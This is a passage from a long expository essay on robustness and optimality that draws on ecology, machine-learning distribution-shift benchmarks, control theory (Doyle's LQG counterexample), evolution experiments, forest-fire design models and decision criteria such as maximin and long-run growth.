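Agreement between the autocorrelation and variance estimates is weak evidence that the method suits the system, although some researchers had taken it as a sign of this. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* that, in a record without gaps, how well the two estimates agree depends mainly on the first data point. They found the same dependence in series of random values with no recovery process behind them.

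Missing data make the two estimates agree less, and clouds hide rainforests from many satellites much more often than they hide dry shrubland. Outliers such as false spikes have little connection with the values before and after them, so they lower the autocorrelation and make the vegetation seem to recover faster than it does.

Measuring recovery directly avoids some of this. In *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, researchers used aerial photographs and transplanted vegetation to study marshes in Europe and North America. Plants took longer to recover where flooding stressed them more. The researchers emphasise that such direct measurements are more powerful than indirect signs such as autocorrelation.

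### Why small pushes may not predict large ones

Suppose that a deviation *x* changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*/*h*)

where *h* is a positive number. When *x* is tiny, the bracket is almost 1 and the deviation shrinks at nearly the same rate for any *h*. If *x* is greater than *h*, however, the bracket is negative and the deviation grows, so the system never returns.

While the random pushes are very small, a system with *h* = 2 and one with *h* = 10 have practically the same autocorrelation and variance. After a push of 3 units, the first never comes back, but the second does. Ecologists often picture this as a ball in a valley. Small movements reveal how steep the ground is near the bottom, but not how far away the ridge is.

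Critical slowing down works as a warning when the recovery rate and the distance to the tipping threshold change together. In the simplest model of a tipping point, d*y*/d*t* = *m* − *y*², the system rests at *y* = √*m* and can't recover if it falls below a threshold at −√*m*. The distance from the resting state to the threshold is 2√*m*, and small deviations from the resting state also shrink at a rate of 2√*m*. Slow recovery in this model therefore means that the threshold is close.

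But we have to know that the system is of this type, and fluctuations around one equilibrium don't show that there is a ridge. Liu and colleagues warn that the indicators can also rise when the valley only becomes wider, which is harmless.

The size of a disturbance also matters. *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass* reports that, in an experiment at Banc d'Arguin, one large disturbance did more damage than several small ones with the same total area. In the highest and most stressed zone, the larger clearing still hadn't recovered after three and a half years. Yet large clearings in the low zone recovered faster than small ones in the high zone, so the recovery of a small patch is hard to interpret without knowing where it grew.

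### Patterns across many systems

The 100 copies of BERT scored almost equally on familiar questions but very differently on altered ones. Other researchers got more encouraging results when they compared models whose scores on familiar examples were far apart.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, each on data like its training data and on data that differed in some way. For 1,060 models that classified small photographs, accuracy on the familiar set accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set, after they stretched both scales near 0 and 100% to make the relationship a straight line. Most models did worse on the new photographs, but by an amount that could be predicted from their accuracy on the familiar set. Neural networks and much older methods fell on the same line.

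Someone who knows the line can predict a new model's accuracy on the shifted data by testing it only on familiar data, which the argument about static environments seems to rule out. However, *Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out that the prediction requires the parameters of the fitted line, which researchers can get only by testing other models on the shifted data.

A year earlier, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had used such lines to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one model is right on 80% of familiar images and 75% of shifted ones, and another on 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images but has lost 14 points where the first lost only 5. To compare them fairly, they defined effective robustness as

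*ρ* = *A*₂ − *β*(*A*₁)

where *A*₁ is accuracy on familiar data, *A*₂ is accuracy on shifted data, and *β*(*A*₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose the line predicts 70% for the first model and 79% for the second. The first then has an effective robustness of 5 points and the second of −3.

Under this definition, we can't infer a model's robustness from its score on the familiar test once the line is fixed. If two models have the same *A*₁, the line predicts the same *A*₂ for both, so any difference in effective robustness comes from their scores on the shifted test.

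A system can score well on effective robustness and still perform worse, as engine B illustrated. Some of the 204 models in the study had been trained to withstand tiny image changes chosen to fool them. On a test with consecutive video frames, these models beat the line by an average of 6.7 points. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore recommended also reporting this change in accuracy, which they called relative robustness.

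Other researchers define robustness as accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on familiar data, rather than as distance from a line. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses this ratio and notes that the two definitions can disagree when models have different accuracies on familiar data. In one of its comparisons, later versions of a model gained accuracy on shifted data, but by less than the general trend predicted from their gains on familiar data.

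### When the pattern breaks

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions from the start. One was detecting tumours in images of breast cancer tissue, where staining and imaging methods differ between hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because those studies compared a biased selection of models.

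*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the tests are at fault in cases where the line does hold. Suppose a model recognises cows partly by the grass behind them. If cows in the new photographs also stand on grass, this shortcut raises accuracy on both the original and the new photographs, and the models fall on a line. A test has to include something like cows on a beach to expose the shortcut. The paper works out when a shift will reveal such a shortcut, and shows that the strong positive trend should disappear under those conditions. Most of the leading tests it examined still had the trend.

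A dataset can follow the line overall while a large part of it shows the opposite trend. Suppose model X scores 80% on familiar data and model Y scores 90%. On new data, X gets 70% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual cases right, while Y gets 90% and 40%. If four cases in ten are unusual, Y still scores higher overall, 70% to 66%, even though it is much worse on the unusual cases.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found such reversals in widely used tests. In some tests, the reversal affected more than half of the shifted data. Chance is a poor explanation, even though they used an algorithm that searches for reversals and would be expected to find a few, because of the number of cases it picked out and the recognisable content those cases shared. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond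 overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that became better at diagnosis overall but worse for patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs.

Results under one perturbation can help predict results under another, but again only up to a point. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that error on other shifted datasets was a better predictor than error on familiar data, which was the best predictor that needed no other shifted dataset. Taori and colleagues found that models that resisted artificial changes, such as added noise, often had little or no advantage on naturally different photographs.

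Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, asked which individual images a model would get wrong after someone displayed or printed them and photographed the result. For 44 models, they applied 18 artificial corruptions to each image and ranked the images by how much confidence the models kept in the right answer. Under mild conditions, an image that later failed ranked as riskier than one that didn't about 85% of the time for screens and 80% for prints. For prints under extreme conditions, the figure was 51%, hardly better than chance.

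The models' confidence on the original images also helped predict failures. The fifth of images with the lowest confidence contained 58% of the failures under mild screen conditions, whereas a random fifth would contain 20%. Ranking the images by results on their corrupted versions raised this to 67%. Performance in one fixed condition can therefore help predict robustness, but measuring how well it did so required photographing the screens.

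### Assuming that performance changes gradually

An engineer who knows how fast performance can change with temperature can fill the gaps between tests, and can also extrapolate from a single one. If an engine's score *f*(*e*) can't change by more than *L* points per degree, a test at temperature *e*₀ guarantees that at any other temperature *e*

*f*(*e*) ≥ *f*(*e*₀) − *L* × |*e* − *e*₀|

If the engine scores 10 at 20 °C and *L* is 0.1, it scores at least 9 at 10 °C and at least 6 at −20 °C, so the test at 20 °C guarantees a minimum score in much colder weather. If *L* is 0.3, the guaranteed minimum at −20 °C is only −2, which is useless because the scale starts at 0.

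The inference therefore depends on *L*, which is itself a statement about robustness and must come from another source, such as tests of similar engines or a theory of how engines work. For a neural network, one can calculate a valid *L* from the weights, because each layer can magnify the difference between two inputs only by a limited amount, but the result is often too large to be useful.

The limit also has to hold at the steepest point in the range. For the forager that does well at *e* = 2 and collapses near *e* = 3, *L* must be very large, and an observer who had watched the forager only at *e* = 2 would have no reason to expect this. Many functions have a similar threshold. A car battery loses power gradually as it gets colder, but the engine either starts or doesn't. The engineer could apply the limit to the battery's power, but would need to know how much power the engine needs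 to start, which also changes with temperature.

Miller and colleagues describe another kind of bound, which needs no assumption about how the model works. A model's accuracy in two environments can't differ by more than a suitable measure of the distance between the environments. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two environments. It is 0 if the environments are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

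Suppose a model is right on 95% of a hospital's tissue images. Next year, nine tenths of the images will come from the same mix as before and one tenth from a new scanner. If the model gets every new scanner image wrong, its overall accuracy will be 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. If it gets them all right, its accuracy will be 95.5%. The hospital can know this range before testing the model on any images from the new scanner.

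This guarantee does not identify robustness from a single environment, because it comes entirely from the nine tenths of the images that haven't changed. For the other tenth, it allows any accuracy at all. If the hospital switches completely to the new scanner and the images are nothing like the old ones, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%. Miller and colleagues call these bounds loose because the accuracies they measured followed a much more regular pattern than the bounds required.

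### What is left of "only"

Gluck and colleagues are right about performance records, but "only" is too strong if it means that someone has to perturb the system itself. A more defensible version of their claim would be:

A record of how well a system performs in one static environment is not enough alone to identify its robustness to changes outside that environment. To infer that robustness without perturbing the system, an observer also needs a premise that links the available evidence to performance under those changes. For a physical system, support for this premise ultimately comes from perturbations of the same system, similar systems, or the materials and processes involved. Calculation can be enough if the system is completely defined by its rules.

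Under this version, a buyer can trust an engine after a test in May if hundreds of the same model have started every January for ten years. The test may show that this engine is in the same condition as the others, in which case the buyer can apply their winter record to it. This version therefore drops the original claim that a static environment "tells us nothing" about robustness.

It also explains why such inferences can fail even when the observations are accurate. The buyer may have measured the engine perfectly in May, but if the manufacturer has since changed the fuel pump, the ten years of January records are evidence about a different engine.

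## Optimality in a fixed environment

Ten years of January records would not tell a buyer whether an engine is the best one for mild weather. For that, the buyer needs to know how its competitors do in mild weather. Local optimality depends on a performance criterion, a set of available alternatives and an environment. Let *f*(*p*, *e*) be the score of policy *p* in environment *e*. A policy *p*₀ is locally optimal in environment *e*₀ if

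*f*(*p*₀, *e*₀) ≥ *f*(*p*, *e*₀) for every available policy *p*

A test of optimality compares different policies in the same environment, while a test of robustness keeps the policy fixed and varies the environment. Watching one system alone therefore establishes neither property. For example, watching a single forager with *p* fixed at 4 while *e* stays at 2 doesn't show how another policy would have done there, or what would happen at *e* = 3. Gluck and colleagues are right that a static environment can be enough to demonstrate optimality, but only if someone tries the alternative policies there or can work out how well they would do.

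Optimality is sometimes easy to establish. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators together earn 6 points a round, and no pair can average more. We therefore know, without observing other pairs, that a pair that always cooperates has the highest possible joint score. Optimality is harder to establish for the forager, because *p* can be any number from 0 to 10. Testing all eleven whole numbers would still not show whether 4.5 is better than 4.

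Gluck and colleagues observe that arguments about robustness versus optimality are usually about whether the best solution for a model is still good outside it. Control theory has an unusually clear example of an optimal solution that is not good outside its model.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best possible controller for a wide class of systems with known linear equations and known random noise. They call these LQG controllers, for linear system, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed that these controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

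His counterexample has two quantities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which the controller should keep near zero:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*

*y* = *x*₁ + *v*

Here *u* is the controller's push and *w* is a random disturbance of intensity *σ*. The only measurement is *y*, which includes noise *v* of intensity 1. Without a push, deviations grow. The goal is to minimize the long-run average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*², so a larger *q* gives deviations more weight relative to pushes.

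The optimal controller contains a filter that estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂. The filter runs a copy of the equations and corrects both estimates in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected measurements, with gain *d*. The controller sets *u* to −*f* times the sum of the estimates. The best values are *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*).

Now suppose that each push has *m* times its expected effect, perhaps because a motor is slightly stronger than its specification, while the filter's equations still assume *m* = 1. Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if

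*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df* > 0 and 1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0

If *q* and *σ* are both 60, then *f* and *d* are both 10. The conditions become 16 + 200(*m* − 1) > 0 and 1 + 100(1 − *m*) > 0, so *m* must be between 0.92 and 1.01. The full test for stability is slightly stricter and raises the lower limit to about 0.93. A motor 2% too strong would make the deviations grow without limit.

The upper limit is 1 + 1/(*df*), so larger values of *q* and *σ* lower it. The limit is about 1.0001 when both are 10,000, and it rises to only 1.0625 as both approach zero.

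The proof of optimality is still correct, because this controller is the best one when *m* is exactly 1. The criterion doesn't include any other value of *m*, so a margin doesn't improve the controller's score. The controller also handles the noise as well as any controller could, because the calculation includes it.

Much of the fragility arises because the controller has to estimate *x*₁ and *x*₂. If it could observe them exactly and still used *f* = 10, the system would be stable at any *m* above 0.2. Engineers already knew that optimal controllers with exact measurements are guaranteed large stability margins. Doyle's example showed that this guarantee does not extend to controllers that rely on a filter.

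Doyle suggested that engineers might recover some robustness by giving up some optimality, for example by designing the filter for noise that isn't there. Suppose *q* is 1 and an engineer designs the filter as if an extremely strong disturbance affected only *x*₂. The resulting controller is stable for *m* from about 0.47 to 167, but it is no longer optimal for the actual noise.

### Fast replicators and robust ones

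Under natural selection, many alternatives also compete in one environment. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues reported an experiment on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors under the same conditions, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

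The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough, because mutations did less damage to its descendants. The researchers called this result "survival of the flattest". Caltech describes the faster programs as occupying a "high and narrow peak" and the slower programs as occupying a lower, flatter peak.

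A calculation shows how the slower program can outcompete the faster one. Edlund and Adami found in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* that as programs adapted to a high mutation rate, the average effect of a mutation fell, until in many cases up to 30% of mutations had no effect. Suppose that 70% of mutations stop a slow program from replicating, 90% stop a fast one, and the rest have no effect. If each copy has *U* independent mutations on average, the fraction of copies that can still replicate is e^(−0.7*U*) for the slow program and e^(−0.9*U*) for the fast one.

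Suppose the fast program makes 1.5 copies for each one the slow program makes. With an average of one mutation per copy, the fast program produces 0.61 working copies and the slow one 0.50. With an average of three, the fast program produces 0.10 and the slow one 0.12. They produce equal numbers of working copies at about two mutations per copy.

By copying speed alone, the fast program is better at any mutation rate. But if the criterion is the number of working descendants and the mutation rate is always high, the slow program is locally optimal. Its robustness to mutation is part of what makes it optimal there, because mutations are constant. In Doyle's example, by contrast, the unexpected value of *m* never occurs in the environment for which the controller is optimal.

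### A forest designed for its sparks

Carlson and Doyle argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that optimisation tends to make systems both robust and fragile. When design or natural selection tunes a system for high output despite a hazard, the system becomes robust to the uncertainties it was designed for but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes.

They illustrated this with a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands somewhere on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of all sites that still have a tree afterwards. Planting more trees raises the yield until so many are connected that one fire can destroy most of them.

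If a forester knows where sparks are likely to fall, the best plan is to put most of the firebreaks there. Take a simpler forest of 120 hectares, half in the west and half in the east, with enough firebreaks to divide it into 20 patches. Nine sparks in ten fall in the west. If all patches within each half are the same size, the best plan is 15 patches of 4 hectares in the west and 5 of 12 hectares in the east. A spark then burns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 hectares on average, compared with 6 hectares if all 20 patches were the same size.

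If the pattern of sparks reverses, however, the average loss under the optimal plan rises to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.2 hectares, while the loss with equal patches stays at 6. Fire records from the years when most sparks fell in the west would show only that the optimal plan was better.

In Carlson and Doyle's model, a computer planted trees one at a time, always choosing the site that most increased the expected yield. This produced compact patches separated by clear firebreaks, with yields above 0.9. But if a forest is designed for one pattern of sparks and sparks then become equally likely everywhere, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree in a firebreak is enough to let a fire through. A randomly planted forest has a much lower yield, but its losses don't depend on where sparks usually fall.

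Carlson and Doyle said that the model was not meant to represent forestry realistically. In a later article, *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they made the stronger claim that this combination of robust and fragile behaviour is an inevitable feature of complexity, not an accident of evolution or engineering.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, replied that much of the danger comes from maximising average yield. Even if the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks fall as expected, the best plan for average yield occasionally loses a huge part of the forest. They replaced the yield with a measure of how much the forester minds a loss,

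*u*(*s*) = (1 − *s*)^α/α

where *s* is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1, maximising *u* is the same as maximising yield. With α = −3, *u* is about −0.33 if nothing burns, −2.7 if half the forest burns and −333 if 90% burns, so the forester will give up a lot of average yield to avoid a disaster.

The forester gave up very little yield by choosing a negative α. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield was 0.904 at α = 1, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. The plans with negative α eliminated any chance of losing the whole forest. Newman and colleagues also conjectured that these plans would better withstand gaps in firebreaks and changes in the sparks, because their largest patches are smaller.

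The drop in performance can be this small because performance often changes little near an optimum. In the forest of 120 hectares, moving one patch from the west to the east leaves 14 patches in the west and 6 in the east. The average loss rises from 4.8 hectares to 4.86, an increase of about 1%, while the largest possible fire shrinks from 12 hectares to 10. If the west and east swap spark frequencies, the average loss is 9.4 hectares, compared with 11.2 under the original layout.

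### Does robustness always cost performance?

Many people think that a system can become robust only by giving up performance. *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation*, an article that uses plants as its main example, states a strong version of this view: "high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency".

Engineers do have a theorem of this kind about feedback. Let *S*(*ω*) be the effect of a disturbance at frequency *ω* when feedback is on, divided by its effect when feedback is off. In 1945, Hendrik Bode published a result which implies that, for a wide class of linear systems that are stable without feedback,

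∫ ln|*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where feedback weakens disturbances, so it has to be positive somewhere else, where feedback makes them stronger. For example, if feedback halves all disturbances in a band 10 units wide, it might make them 1.41 times as strong in a band 20 units wide, because 10 × ln 2 = 20 × ln √2. If the system is unstable without feedback, as Doyle's was, the integral is greater than zero and the balance is even worse.

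In 2007, Kitano suggested that biological robustness might be conserved in a similar way. If every possible perturbation were equally likely, any gain in robustness to some perturbations would come with an equal loss of robustness to others, so retuning a system would not change its total score on his measure.

A law like this would still allow a system to become more robust to the perturbations it faces. If all the important disturbances are in the band where feedback halves them, it doesn't matter much that others would become stronger. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* gives a biological example in which feedback can keep a tissue's output of cells steady when growth and death rates change, but makes the output depend on the strength of the feedback. That is an improvement if the feedback is more reliable than the growth and death rates.

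In *Violations of robustness trade-offs*, Kitano (2010) later argued that trade-offs may hold only when a system is sufficiently optimised. A system whose design can still be improved may gain robustness without an equal loss elsewhere.

An owner who replaces engine A or B with C gives up no performance in any weather. Replacing C with D gains a point in both cold and hot weather but loses one in mild weather. C and D, but not A and B, are on the Pareto front, the set of options that no available alternative can beat in one respect without being worse in another.

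On the Pareto front, some trade-offs are unavoidable. Any beam that can carry eleven tonnes is heavier than the lightest beam that can carry ten.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation*, looked for such fronts in models of five small gene circuits. They measured sensitivity as the percentage change in the amount of a protein when one parameter changes by 1%. In one circuit, a protein suppresses its own production. In a standard version of this model, the amount of protein *x* settles where

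*x*(1 + *x*ⁿ) = α

Here α is the strength of the feedback and *n* describes how sharply production falls as the protein accumulates. For *n* = 2, the sensitivities are as follows.

| Feedback strength α | Amount of protein *x* | Effect on *x* of a 1% rise in α | Effect on *x* of a 1% rise in *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.5 | +0.71% | +0.20% |
| 2 | 1 | +0.50% | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | +0.38% | −0.43% |

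Raising α from 0.625 to 2 makes the circuit less sensitive to both α and *n*, but raising it further to 10 makes the circuit less sensitive to α and more sensitive to *n*. So there is a trade-off only above a strength of 2, much as one would expect from Kitano's argument.

Tran and colleagues found trade-offs in this circuit and one other, but not in the remaining three. A circuit without a trade-off can still be sensitive. In one of those three, a protein stimulates its own production, and a 1% change in the feedback strength always changes the amount of protein by more than 1%.

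Results for other systems are similarly mixed. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, provide analytical and numerical evidence that networks with linear dynamics cannot maximize both robustness to changes in their connections and performance in tasks such as responding to signals. But *Quantifying Global Tolerance of Biochemical Systems*, a study of simple metabolic cycles, found that whenever changing one parameter improved some aspect of performance but made the cycle less tolerant, changing a second parameter could improve both.

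Evolution experiments can test whether adapting to one environment makes organisms worse in another. Albert Bennett measured how well 24 populations of *E. coli* that had adapted to 20 °C coped with 40 °C. According to UCI News' *Testing the predictability of evolution*, two-thirds of them had lost performance at 40 °C, so the other third had adapted to the cold without this trade-off. *In the Light of Evolution* (2007), which includes the study, points out that comparisons between existing species are weaker evidence, because researchers don't know what the ancestors were like or in what order abilities appeared and disappeared.

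Trivellin and colleagues' comparison of yeast strains provides this weaker kind of evidence. Robustness was associated with lower performance for ethanol yield, biomass yield and dry weight, but with higher performance for growth rate. They suggest that natural selection has favoured fast growth in many environments but doesn't usually favour high yields.

This looks like the opposite of what Kitano proposed, since the trade-offs appeared in the functions that evolution had presumably optimised less. But a correlation between strains can't show whether Kitano was right, because strains that are all well below the Pareto front can show either pattern. Finding out whether a system has to give up performance to become more robust requires knowing which alternatives are available, as does claiming that the system is locally optimal.

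### How robustness can weaken a system's parts

Robustness and performance can also affect each other over evolutionary time. Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, gives the example of glasses. If glasses correct poor eyesight, natural selection acts less strongly against it. Over many generations, natural eyesight may get worse, even if people see better with glasses than their ancestors did without them.

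His main model is of a receptor, a molecule that should respond to one kind of signalling molecule and ignore others. Wrong molecules tend to detach sooner than right ones, so the receptor makes fewer mistakes if it responds only after a delay *τ*. It also makes fewer mistakes if it is better at telling the molecules apart, an ability that Frank calls *δ*. The delay acts as a buffer because it protects the organism from the receptor's errors. Fitness is

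*w* = e^(−*cδ*) × e^(−*τ*) × (1 − *b*e^(−(1+*δ*)*τ*))

The first factor is the penalty for a more discriminating receptor. The second is the chance that a correct molecule stays attached long enough, which falls as the delay gets longer. The third is the damage from false signals, where *b* measures how common and harmful they are.

Suppose *c* is 0.1 and *b* rises from 1 to 10. At *b* = 1, the best values are *δ* = 3.0 and a delay of *τ* = 0.40. If the delay couldn't change, *δ* would have to rise to 8.8 to maximize fitness at *b* = 10. If both can evolve, the delay increases to 0.66 and *δ* rises only to 5.6. The receptor is then much less discriminating than with a fixed delay, but the organism's fitness is about 15% higher.

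Frank calls the receptor's lower performance maladaptation, but only compared with what would have evolved without the extra buffering. The receptor is the best one for an organism with that delay, although someone who tested it alone might think evolution had done a poor job.

He describes two ways buffering can weaken a part. Selection may favour a version that uses fewer resources, because high performance no longer brings as much benefit, and harmful mutations may accumulate because they do less damage. He expects the first effect to be stronger in most cases, since mutation is a relatively weak force. Once a part has become worse, adding another buffer may be advantageous, so a system can end up with layers of protection around components that use few resources.

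This decline can be hard to detect from the system's overall performance. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* notes that when a measured output is robust to a parameter, the parameter's value is difficult to infer from that output. For example, someone who can barely read a street sign without glasses may get a perfect score on an eye test while wearing them.

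## Optimality across many environments

Doyle's controller and the optimal forest failed under conditions that their criteria did not include. An obvious remedy is to include those conditions in the criterion and look for the system that does best over all of them. Gluck and colleagues concede that this kind of optimality is harder to distinguish from robustness. How much the two differ depends on how the criterion combines results from different environments.

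### Three ways to combine environments

Let *f*(*p*, *e*) again be the performance of policy *p* in environment *e*, and let π(*e*) be the probability of that environment. Three common criteria tell us to choose the policy with the highest value of:

- the average, Σ π(*e*) *f*(*p*, *e*)
- the worst case, min *f*(*p*, *e*) over all listed environments
- long-run growth, Σ π(*e*) ln *f*(*p*, *e*)

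The average suits results that add up.

The worst-case criterion, often called maximin, goes back to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who used game theory to analyse decisions in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In effect, the decision maker chooses first and then faces the least favourable condition for that choice.

The growth criterion suits results that multiply over time. A population that triples one year and halves the next has grown by a factor of 1.5 over the two years. Logarithms turn such products into sums, so the policy with the highest average logarithm of the growth factor grows fastest in the long run.

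Whether engine A or engine B is better depends on the criterion. A scores 10 in mild weather and 2 otherwise, while B always scores 7. If mild weather has probability *m*, A's average is 10*m* + 2(1 − *m*) = 2 + 8*m*, so A has the higher average when *m* is above 62.5%.

To apply the growth criterion, suppose the scores belong to two plants, and each score is the number of seeds that one seed leaves a year later. Plant A then multiplies by 10 in mild years and by 2 in other years. Its long-run growth factor is 10^*m* × 2^(1 − *m*), which is greater than 7 only when *m* is above about 78%.

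| Criterion | A | B | A is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 + 8*m* | 7 | *m* is above 62.5% |
| Long-run growth | 2 × 5^*m* | 7 | *m* is above about 78% |
| Worst case | 2 | 7 | never, unless all weather is mild |

If 70% of years are mild, plant A has the higher average, 7.6 to 7. But after ten years, seven of them mild, one seed of plant A has 80 million descendants and one seed of plant B has about 282 million.

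### One egg or two

Gluck and colleagues give an example in which natural selection favours the less robust choice. A bird breeds once a year and lays one egg or two. The chicks' calls attract predators, and two chicks attract them more than one does. If a predator is in the area, it finds a nest with one egg with probability 0.1 and a nest with two eggs with probability 0.9, and it kills all the young.

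With a predator present, one egg produces 0.9 surviving young on average and two eggs produce 0.2. Without a predator, one egg produces 1 and two eggs produce 2. If predators are present half the time, one egg averages 0.95 survivors and two eggs average 1.10, so selection favours two eggs. But a predator reduces the expected number of surviving young by 90% for a bird that lays two eggs, compared with only 10% for a bird that lays one.

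Whether one egg or two is better depends on how common predators are. If a predator is present with probability *q*, one egg averages 1 − 0.1*q* survivors and two eggs average 2 − 1.8*q*. One egg is better when 1.7*q* > 1, or when *q* is above about 59%.

The example also assumes that each nest's luck is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that predators come to the whole region in some years and stay away in others. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each bird lives for one year, each surviving chick becomes one bird the next year, and there are 1,000 birds of each type at the start.

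With independent nests, about 599 one-egg birds are left after ten years, and the two-egg type has grown to about 2,594. If predators instead come to every nest in five of the ten years, about 590 one-egg birds and only ten two-egg birds are left. The average number of survivors per nest over good and bad years is the same in both cases, but the losses multiply when all nests share the same bad years. In that case, one egg is the better choice if predators come in more than about 32% of years.

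Selection can favour even greater risks. A few male elephant seals monopolise most of the breeding females, so a male may benefit from risking a lot to become dominant. Gluck and colleagues write that the adaptive strategies in such cases are "far from robust".

### Seeds that wait

In the example of an annual plant, each seed either germinates in spring or stays dormant for another year, with no sign yet of what the summer will be like. A seedling produces many seeds in a good year and dies in a bad one, while a dormant seed survives either. The plant's strategy is the share *g* of its seeds that germinate.

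The chapter gives no numbers for this case, so suppose that eight years in ten are good and that each germinated seed then leaves 10 seeds. The number of seeds is multiplied by 10*g* + (1 − *g*) = 1 + 9*g* in a good year and by 1 − *g* in a bad one. The yearly mean is

0.8(1 + 9*g*) + 0.2(1 − *g*) = 1 + 7*g*

which is highest when every seed germinates. The long-run growth rate is

*G*(*g*) = 0.8 ln(1 + 9*g*) + 0.2 ln(1 − *g*)

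Its slope is 7.2/(1 + 9*g*) − 0.2/(1 − *g*), which is zero at *g* = 7/9.

| Share that germinates | Good year | Bad year | Yearly mean | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 7/9 | 8 | 0.22 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 9.55 | 0.05 | 7.65 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If every seed germinates, one seed has an 11% chance of having ten billion descendants after ten years and an 89% chance of having none. The expected number is 1.07 billion, but plants with this strategy die out in the first bad year, however high that number is.

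The best strategy here is different under each of the three criteria. Germinating every seed gives the highest average, and germinating 7/9 of them gives the highest growth. Germinating none gives the best worst case, because a seed that never germinates is safe from bad summers, but a plant that did this would never reproduce.

Biologists call the intermediate strategy bet-hedging. Gluck and colleagues say that selection favours it because it is more robust to the seasons. It is more robust than full germination, but the population still grows eightfold in a good year and shrinks by almost 80% in a bad one. Under the growth criterion, avoiding ruin matters much more than keeping the population steady.

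Bet-hedging may also explain some differences between individual animals. According to *Behavior Individuality*, fruit flies with the same genes may behave differently because a genotype that produces a range of behaviours is likely to produce some that suit whatever conditions arise.

Investors use the same mathematics, which they call the Kelly criterion. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that maximising long-run growth is optimal only for investors whose attitude to risk fits a logarithmic utility function. The case for the criterion is stronger in biology, because the lineage that grows fastest in the long run eventually makes up almost the whole population, regardless of attitudes to risk.

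### Writing robustness into the criterion

Any summary of a performance curve can serve as a criterion, including one that accounts for robustness, such as the mean minus twice the standard deviation. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, engine B scores 7 on this criterion and engine C about 6.8. B therefore ranks above C, even though C runs better in all three kinds of weather.

A theorem in Wald's (1947) *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* helps to separate sensible criteria from ones like this. It concerns decision rules that are best on average for some set of probabilities, which statisticians call Bayes solutions. Under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well whatever the true state of the world. No probabilities could make B's average higher than C's, so a buyer who could have had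 C cannot justify B as the better choice on average.

The theorem can also rule out options that no single alternative beats. Suppose only A, B and a new engine M are for sale, and M scores 8 in mild weather and 4 otherwise. A is worse than M in the cold and B is worse than M in mild weather, but M never has the highest average, whatever the probabilities. A fleet owner who bought one A for every two Bs would average 8 per engine in mild weather, the same as M, and about 5.3 otherwise, which is better than M.

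Suppose a cautious buyer chooses B over A because its worst case is better. Another buyer, who cares only about the average, also chooses B because she expects mild weather less than 62.5% of the time. We can't tell from their purchases which of them cares about the worst case. This is the best argument for treating robustness as a kind of optimality, since every choice that someone might defend as robust either maximises some average or has an alternative that does so and is at least as good.

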